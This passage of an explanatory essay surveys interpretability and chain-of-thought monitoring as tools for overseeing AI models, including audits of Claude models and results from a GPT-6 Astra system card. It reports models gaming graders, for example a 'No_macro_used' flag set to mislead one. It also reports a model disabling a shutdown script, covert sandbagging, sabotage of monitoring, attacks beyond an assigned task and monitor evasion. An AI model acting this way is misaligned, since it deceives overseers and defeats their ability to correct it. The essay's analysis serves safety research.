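In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a simpler approach. Their Jacobian lens measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.) For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations at the same token and at every later one, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

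J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They then multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the model's own procedure for turning its final activations into words, which gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out the words that an activation generally disposes the model to produce, rather than those the model is about to produce in one context.

In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it, and when the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

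They then tested whether this readable part of the activity has a special role. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens can express, which typically held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. With the readable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

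Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe holds the brain's consciously accessible contents, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. If the comparison holds, an overseer might learn a lot about a model's deliberate reasoning by reading a small fraction of its activity. Planning a lie over several steps would probably involve that fraction.

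One of their own experiments shows that information can shape what a model writes without appearing in the lens. When the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. It appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. A deceptive habit that runs as automatically as choosing a tense might not appear either.

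The experiments also bear on whether models can hide their thoughts. When the models were told to ignore a concept, it appeared in the lens less often than when they were told to think about it, but more often than with no instruction. Without an instruction, it almost never appeared. The models' control was therefore imperfect, but nobody had trained them to evade the lens, so the results are weak evidence about a model that has learned to.

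The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method.

### What these tools have found in released models

The best-known use of interpretability tools in a safety audit was on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. Jack Lindsey's team at the company suspected that the model was recognising the tests. They found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

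Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with the lens. It sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional" during alignment tests, and removing the representations of those words could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

These results are strong evidence that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is harder to interpret because steering puts a model into a state it might never reach by itself, and the team's correction was only partial. The rate in real use could be higher or lower.

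Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness more systematically in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each, and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A separate AI model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so an overseer who relied on its written suspicions would have seen none.

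Since nobody can observe what the model "believed", the researchers checked whether the measurement changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual request from someone in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. On six evaluations, the measurement rose when the researchers steered the model towards a sense of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

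The method did badly on one test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It detected the model's suspicion of being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't reveal it. The researchers advise using the measurement to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

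Other findings from the same audit look more like debugging. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the team to look for and find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

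A third case resembles the billing agent's false report. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. A circuit trace showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this had outweighed the tool's result. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. The engineer could not have determined from the output alone whether the model had planned the deception.

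The most troubling example comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands) for a task. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Descriptions of its activations referred to someone grading the work and described the variable as a way to mislead that grader. The model did not mention this in its written output.

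The team tried to study this kind of hidden reasoning about rewards in Opus 4.6, using a toy prompt that asks for an odd number while hinting that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it doesn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

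In most of these cases, the overseers already had a suspicious transcript or test result, and the internal tools helped them explain it. This is valuable, but discovering deception in a model that has given no cause for suspicion is a different task.

### The case for optimism

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's hope for a process that works like a compiler in reverse. A compiler turns code that people can read into code that only machines can easily use, and this process would turn a neural network into code that people can understand. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the model. His intuition is that networks learn meaningful features and that, with enough effort, people could examine them all. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that people already mathematically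 verify large pieces of human-written software, including versions of the Linux kernel.

Olah also drew a curve of how readable models become as they grow more capable. The simplest models are easy to read. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts become crisper as models improve further, and Olah expected this to continue until around human level. After that, he expected readability to fall as models move to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

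His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. This is thin support for a claim about superhuman language models. The 2026 work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adds a little more. They trained their method on three Claude models, and the descriptions for the most capable, Opus 4.6, were the most informative on four of five tests. But those descriptions accounted for less of the variation in the model's activations, and the researchers warn against treating the three models as a controlled comparison.

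If the curve is right, tools for reading a model's internals will work up to human-level AI but perhaps not far beyond it. Olah thought such tools would still be very useful if AI progress is gradual. Hubinger suspected that the curve's final fall reflects only the limits of a human reader, and that an overseer with AI assistance might avoid it.

Amodei puts more weight on recent progress. He says that a year before he wrote, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it, but by 2025 researchers could do both. He hopes for a "brain scan", or "MRI for AI", that developers would use as doctors do, to find a problem, treat it, and scan again to check whether the treatment is working. He announced that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

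Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope base their argument on the access developers have to a model. Developers can read and change every number in it, which nobody can do with a human brain, and can rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like. The obvious objection is that changing a number is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it does. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Lindsey's team was far from understanding the whole model, but it knew enough about one direction to change the result of an audit.

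### The case for pessimism

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In his May 2025 essay he gave six reasons for changing his mind. One, the difficulty of proving that a model contains no deception, applies to any tool. The other five are more specific to reading a model's internals.

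1. The tools miss things. Superposition smears concepts across many neurons, sparse autoencoders have errors, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
2. Progress is hard to measure, because nobody knows what is really going on inside a model and researchers have to rely on stand-ins of varying quality.
3. Models seem to combine some clean, readable structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb and special cases. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't sure.
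4. Most of the best results so far came from toy models or outdated ones. Scaling up probably requires a lot of AI labour, which adds errors of its own.
5. A clever model might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

The 2026 methods have weakened the fourth reason, since they work on some of Anthropic's most capable models. But they also illustrate the second reason, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had nothing to compare their measure of evaluation awareness with and had to test it indirectly.

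Nanda complains that people who list the flaws of black-box tests often fail to hold internal tests to the same standard. He isn't arguing that black-box tests are better. He is not very confident in his forecast, because large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem could change the outcome in ways he can't predict.

Under the new approach that Nanda announced in December 2025, his team picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task on current models, and uses whatever method works.

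Sparse autoencoders were a major reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features. Looking back, they couldn't say how much a given improvement on that measure mattered. They learned more from practical tests, whose results were often disappointing. They had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from models also went poorly. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did no better than simple steering. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

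They also describe an investigation that didn't need tools for reading the model's internal computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

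Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that simpler methods usually work better than interpretability, and the Gemini case fits his argument. But the simpler method worked there because the explanation was in the written reasoning. In the Mythos Preview case, the written output contained no trace of the trick, so reading it would not have helped.

### Replies to the pessimists

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving a personal view, defends the goal of full understanding. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by inserting print statements. Each statement yields a few bits of information, and together they can give a misleading picture. Switching to a debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks full understanding matters most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, as when the model may be scheming.

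He also argues that the first AI systems to match people in every area may look quite different from today's models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. A researcher can replace parts of a model with the explanation of what they do, or switch off everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, though a pessimist could fairly cite it as evidence that full understanding is far away.

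Gao's main example of progress is his team's work on "circuit sparsity", in which they train models with far fewer connections. For behaviour about as complex as in the 2022 study, they found circuits of only half a dozen attention channels and neurons, simple enough to understand fully in about a day. But these are small models that the team built to be readable. Gao thinks the approach could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and accepts that it can't scale to the most capable models by itself.

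One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering even a single question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are only better supported than those of the practical camp, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that practical methods all amount to finding a signal and optimising against it, which teaches models to hide the signal. Full understanding might hold up better, because developers could fix the cause of a problem.

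Another criticism of the practical turn, made in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that it combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying internals, but their results are judged against simple methods that don't require it, so only work that beats a metric survives, whether or not it explains anything. The essay's example is natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of an autoencoder's description, so these tools don't provide understanding in the strict sense. The descriptions may also include false reports of the very thoughts an overseer is looking for, so the tools might not provide safety either.

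The first half of this criticism is correct, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede, but the second half is too strong. In the language-switching case, the descriptions led the team to find faulty training data, and in the arithmetic case an independent tool supported the same explanation. Unreliable descriptions can still provide good leads if someone checks them. The criticism is stronger where no check is available, as with the claim that Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader. The contradiction between the script and its label supports that description but doesn't establish what the model was computing.

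*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* questions whether the practical approach could ever deliver anything comparable to the guarantee that full understanding might one day provide, such as certainty that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs. Nanda would answer that the practical approach can't provide a guarantee and that nothing else is likely to either, which is why he wants a portfolio of tools.

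A similar disagreement followed Segerie's essay. One critic said it is a mistake to demand a practical use for basic science in advance, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before understanding it, but agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability. Nanda's team thinks part of the field should keep pursuing ambitious goals, and mainly argues that the next researcher to join should do something more practical. The two camps therefore disagree more about what the research will achieve than about which research to fund.

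### How close Anthropic is to its 2027 goal

Amodei's goal is for the tools to detect "most" problems and to do so "reliably". The audits of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show that internal tools can detect some important problems that outside tests miss or can't explain. This is progress since 2025, when Amodei could point mainly to an exercise in which teams looked for a flaw that colleagues had planted.

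Methods for reading a model's internal computation are not yet reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against trusting individual claims in the descriptions their method produces. The method missed suspicions that Opus 4.6 had openly written down, and it can't cover all of a long transcript. The Jacobian lens leaves out at least 90% of the variance in a model's activity, and it is not yet known how much of what matters for safety lies in that remainder.

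Nobody can tell from these audits whether the tools detect most problems, because nobody knows how many problems the released models have. If Anthropic's tools found five, there could have been six or sixty in total. Estimating the share of problems the tools catch requires testing them on models whose problems are already known.

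## Reading the reasoning a model writes down

A reasoning model's chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it without a probe or an autoencoder. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls monitoring this text the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training has worked. But the text is only useful if it is related to how the model reached its answer.

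### Why the text can be evidence

A language model runs through its layers again for each token it writes. When it computes a later token, it can use the activations from earlier ones, but this only moves information up the layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

The number of layers in a model limits how much step-by-step work it can do without writing anything down. A hypothetical model with 100 layers can perform at most about 100 steps that each depend on the one before if it answers immediately. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the limit rises to about 100,000.

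Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text a model writes, which serves as its working memory. They also expect people to be able to read that text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

Some misconduct doesn't need working memory. The billing agent could rewrite the fortieth test without writing a word about why. If it did write that changing the test would be quicker, it would do so only out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud. But if the agent had to hide the fault for six months, remember what it had told each engineer, and keep the forged test results consistent, it would probably need notes. Korbak and colleagues call this necessity. The habit can disappear when training changes or when the model learns that someone is reading, whereas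 the need for notes lasts until the model can do the same work silently.

A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of safety on any task the model could do without writing out its reasoning. Even on a hard task, the model might write down only the harmless-looking parts of a plan. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require extended reasoning. They leave open whether all do, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work in which a single bad action could cause severe harm.

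The way reasoning models are trained is also a reason to expect their written reasoning to be candid. When an ordinary chatbot is asked to think step by step, its reasoning has to look helpful and harmless, like everything else it writes. Developers of reasoning models have mostly graded only the final result. Pachocki argues that a model trained this way has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. This argument fails if developers start penalising suspicious thoughts. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from that kind of pressure.

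### Faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't check this directly because they have no independent record of the model's reasoning. Instead, they introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In a typical test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A much more often than to the other options, the hint is affecting its answers. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

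*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary prompts with no planted hint, though in a fairly low percentage of responses. The researchers expect even a low rate to matter as agents take on longer tasks and as developers generate many answers to a question and keep the best.

Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may come from the tests. Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that models mentioned the hint much more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. In some of the models he tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. He also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it. In such cases, the text contributes to the answer but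 leaves out where the idea came from.

The difficulty of the task also matters, as the argument from working memory predicts. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks. In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…*, Dhoot repeated the work on 11 models from six families. The rate at which the models followed hints without acknowledging them was well above the baseline for simple hints, but close to it for hints that took some computation to use. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without mentioning it, but if it has to decode the hint first, it tends to write out the decoding.

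METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks that faithfulness is the wrong standard for most safety work. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it asks instead whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and reports experiments suggesting that the text might. METR recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. An engineer who finds "change test 40" on an agent's scratchpad has the information she needs, even if the scratchpad omits most of the reasoning that led to it.

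The hint test is also becoming somewhat less useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the planted hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If a model ignores the hint, researchers learn nothing from its failure to mention it. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on…* argues that the test remains usable on at least some models.

### Monitorability

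Monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader as well as the model, since a better monitor may get more out of the same page.

Early results were encouraging. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, while it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o could catch o3-mini exploiting flaws in the grading, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. Models often wrote explicitly what they were doing. Korbak and colleagues quote chains of thought that include "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

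They nevertheless called the opportunity "fragile" and listed four ways developers might lose it. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English. Developers might grade the text directly. Pressure on the final answers could affect the text indirectly, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that researchers "got lucky" that models reason in natural language at all.

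Grading the text itself is one way to track such a decline. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has an AI model score each chain of thought for legibility (how well a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to produce the answer). A complete argument in a different language from the prompt can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. The grading takes little compute, but a well-written rationalisation could score highly on both measures.

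OpenAI tests prediction more directly. The suite described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) consists of 13 evaluations across 24 environments, and uses three methods:

- Intervention: the testers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: the model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and the monitor has to say which steps it took.
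- Outcome: the model does a task where software can verify some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict that property.

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

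In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked better than reading actions and outputs in almost every setting, and models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. Monitorability was very low on at least one test, which measured whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

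OpenAI also found two ways to make models easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can roughly match a larger one that thinks briefly, and it gives monitors more reasoning to read. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Monitors also did better when OpenAI asked the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The benefit came more from what the model wrote while thinking about the question than from its reply.

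### Controllability

Controllability is how much a model can shape its chain of thought. It matters because a model that can't avoid using a forbidden word in its reasoning probably can't leave out a forbidden plan either.

In its March 2026 study, OpenAI measured this with a test suite called CoT-Control. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine questions from standard benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain keywords. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains of thought. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

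Several findings suggested that models' weak control over their written reasoning was a stable limitation. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during one reinforcement learning run on an open model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI used software to search for prompts that would improve control, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

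OpenAI acknowledged that following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a plan. It also didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, so it described the test as an early warning. It promised to report the score for future models.

### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary conditions

The warning came within six months, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's control over its chain of thought depends heavily on the chain's length, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The rise therefore began before Astra. It also varies across the new generation, since GPT-6 Sol, released later that month, scored 23.2%.

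Astra's increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reports. One question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", with an instruction to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both discussed the instruction and then broke it. The question required only recall, so Astra had no need for working memory, but the example shows that in such cases the text may have little to do with the answer.

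OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite on Astra without giving the model any reason to hide. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing at all. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. If the engineer could make Astra write as much as Sol, she would regain most of the lost monitoring performance.

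On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when their chains of thought were equally long. Material that OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to that material. Hint tests were designed to find this kind of unfaithfulness. On a coding test, Astra also tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal tidying of the code, whereas Sol would say that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning.

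Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but some came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

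AISI examined Astra before release and found the same weaknesses by other means. It tested how well models solve maths problems without writing any reasoning, and rated each problem by how long it would take a person. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found that it was more compressed than Sol's and more often contained unclear phrases.

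### GPT-6 Astra when told to evade its monitors

The most alarming results come from tests of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbagged undetected could be released with too few.

OpenAI told the models Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, but nearly all of Sol's. On a set of software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

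Sabotage was much easier to catch, because it requires actions. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding work along with a secret assignment, such as disabling a monitoring service. Astra was far better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the reasoning, but a sensitive monitor that also saw the actions almost always caught it. OpenAI's production system was judged by a stricter standard and did less well, sometimes failing to give a case the priority that alerts the security team immediately.

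Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide, but Astra can also become harder to monitor when it is only told that a monitor is present. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message telling Astra about such a monitor, without asking it to hide anything, this monitor's catch rate fell substantially. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack. The same kind of notice made little difference on the test of dangerous knowledge, and nobody yet knows when to expect an effect.

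Astra could also make itself look less monitorable on one of OpenAI's tests when told to, but it couldn't make itself look more monitorable. OpenAI takes this as a sign that a misaligned model might be able to distort the results of such tests.

### No sign of coded reasoning

A model could in principle hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text by using words that mean something different to the model than to the reader. Researchers call this steganography. It would undermine the argument from working memory, because the model would still write down its plan but nobody could read it.

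OpenAI tested models by giving them a coding task and a secret maths problem to solve along the way. It chose problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so that Astra couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve as its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor checking its full activity for irrelevant maths detected this every time.

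OpenAI infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that doesn't need written reasoning. That is probably too reassuring, because the secret problem was maths and the monitor knew to look for maths, whereas the reasoning behind a harmful plan may look like ordinary work. The billing agent could openly list every invoice, deadline and reviewer, which it needs for its job anyway, and silently decide what to do with the list. It would have to hide only that last step, which might be short. The experiment does show that Astra can't conceal a long calculation that would look out of place, which is still a serious constraint.

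### Less monitorable but better behaved

Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, several of which OpenAI built after it had finished training Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by a reviewing model | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
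| Caused an unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

An optimist can argue that a model that misbehaves less needs less monitoring. The other rows of the table are stronger evidence of less misbehaviour than the last row, because they depend on what the model did, while the last row depends on what the monitor caught. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by judging the model's chain of thought. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, but the monitor had caught half as much of it, the number of flags would also have dropped by half.

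They have their own weakness, evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured over three days of testing weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of the runs, AISI could see from the chain of thought that Astra had considered the limits of its task every time and had often gone beyond them anyway. AISI could also see that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to say what Astra would do on a real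 network.

### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had changed the model's architecture to use a technique called recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) explains that in a standard model, each token passes through every layer once. With recurrent depth, a block of layers takes its own output as input and runs again, perhaps several times, before the model writes anything.

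Suppose that in the invented model with 100 layers, a block of 20 layers runs five times instead of once. The model can then do about 180 dependent steps before each token instead of 100. Developers like the technique because it makes a model of a given size more capable. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But the extra steps produce no text, so they weaken the reason to expect a plan to appear in the model's written reasoning.

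Astra still writes a chain of thought, and Pachocki said on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from being able to plan for hours without writing down its reasoning. Kahn found that several of the alarmed safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might.

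Whether recurrent depth caused the drop in monitorability is in dispute. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI was confident architectural changes were not responsible. OpenAI's claim in the system card is narrower. It is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain the change in controllability, which it found increased over the course of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki made a broader claim on X, that monitoring is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

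OpenAI reports that models with more control over their chain of thought are also better at working without one. Recurrent depth is a way for models to do more without a chain of thought, so the architecture could have contributed indirectly to that control. Neither this correlation nor The Information's report can settle whether it did. OpenAI could largely settle the question by training two otherwise identical models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and publishing their scores.

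OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one for anyone relying on written reasoning. A company can drop an architecture, but if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, every developer will face the problem.

### What each side can now claim

Pachocki himself writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do much more than before without writing any reasoning down.

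Pessimists in 2025 foresaw much of this. Korbak and colleagues warned that future models might override their habit of thinking out loud, and that fewer tasks would need written reasoning as models became able to do more in their activations. They also named recurrent architectures as a threat. Their fear that the text would gradually become unreadable has come true only slightly, since AISI can still follow most of what Astra writes.

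The evidence from early 2026 was a poor guide to what came later. OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their chains of thought, but it made Astra better at this. Anyone who had extended the March trend to September would have expected even less control. That is a reason to distrust forecasts that monitorability will rise or fall, including the forecast that it will keep falling at this rate.

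Optimists can still point out that monitors given both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage in OpenAI's tests, and that Astra still has to write out long calculations and apparently can't do so in coded form. Much of the loss in ordinary conditions comes from short chains of thought, and OpenAI's earlier results suggest remedies, such as using a smaller model that thinks for longer or asking follow-up questions. OpenAI hasn't shown that these remedies work as well on Astra. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of the text with monitors trained on the model's activations.

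Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 warning, now works at OpenAI on finding out why controllability has risen. In a post quoted by The Stack, he said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". How worrying the trend is depends largely on how much reasoning a dangerous plan would require. Astra would probably have to write down much of its reasoning for a plan that took days of careful work, but AISI's maths result suggests that it might not have to write anything for one that took half an hour's thought.

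## Testing the tools on models whose secrets are known

To measure how often a lie detector misses lies or raises false alarms, researchers have to test it on statements they already know to be lies and others they know to be honest. Nobody has a set of models confirmed to deceive people strategically without being made to, so researchers have built substitutes, mostly by training a flaw into a model and asking colleagues to find it. The value of these tests depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble ones that arise naturally, and on how many test models there are.

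### Why a lie is hard to label

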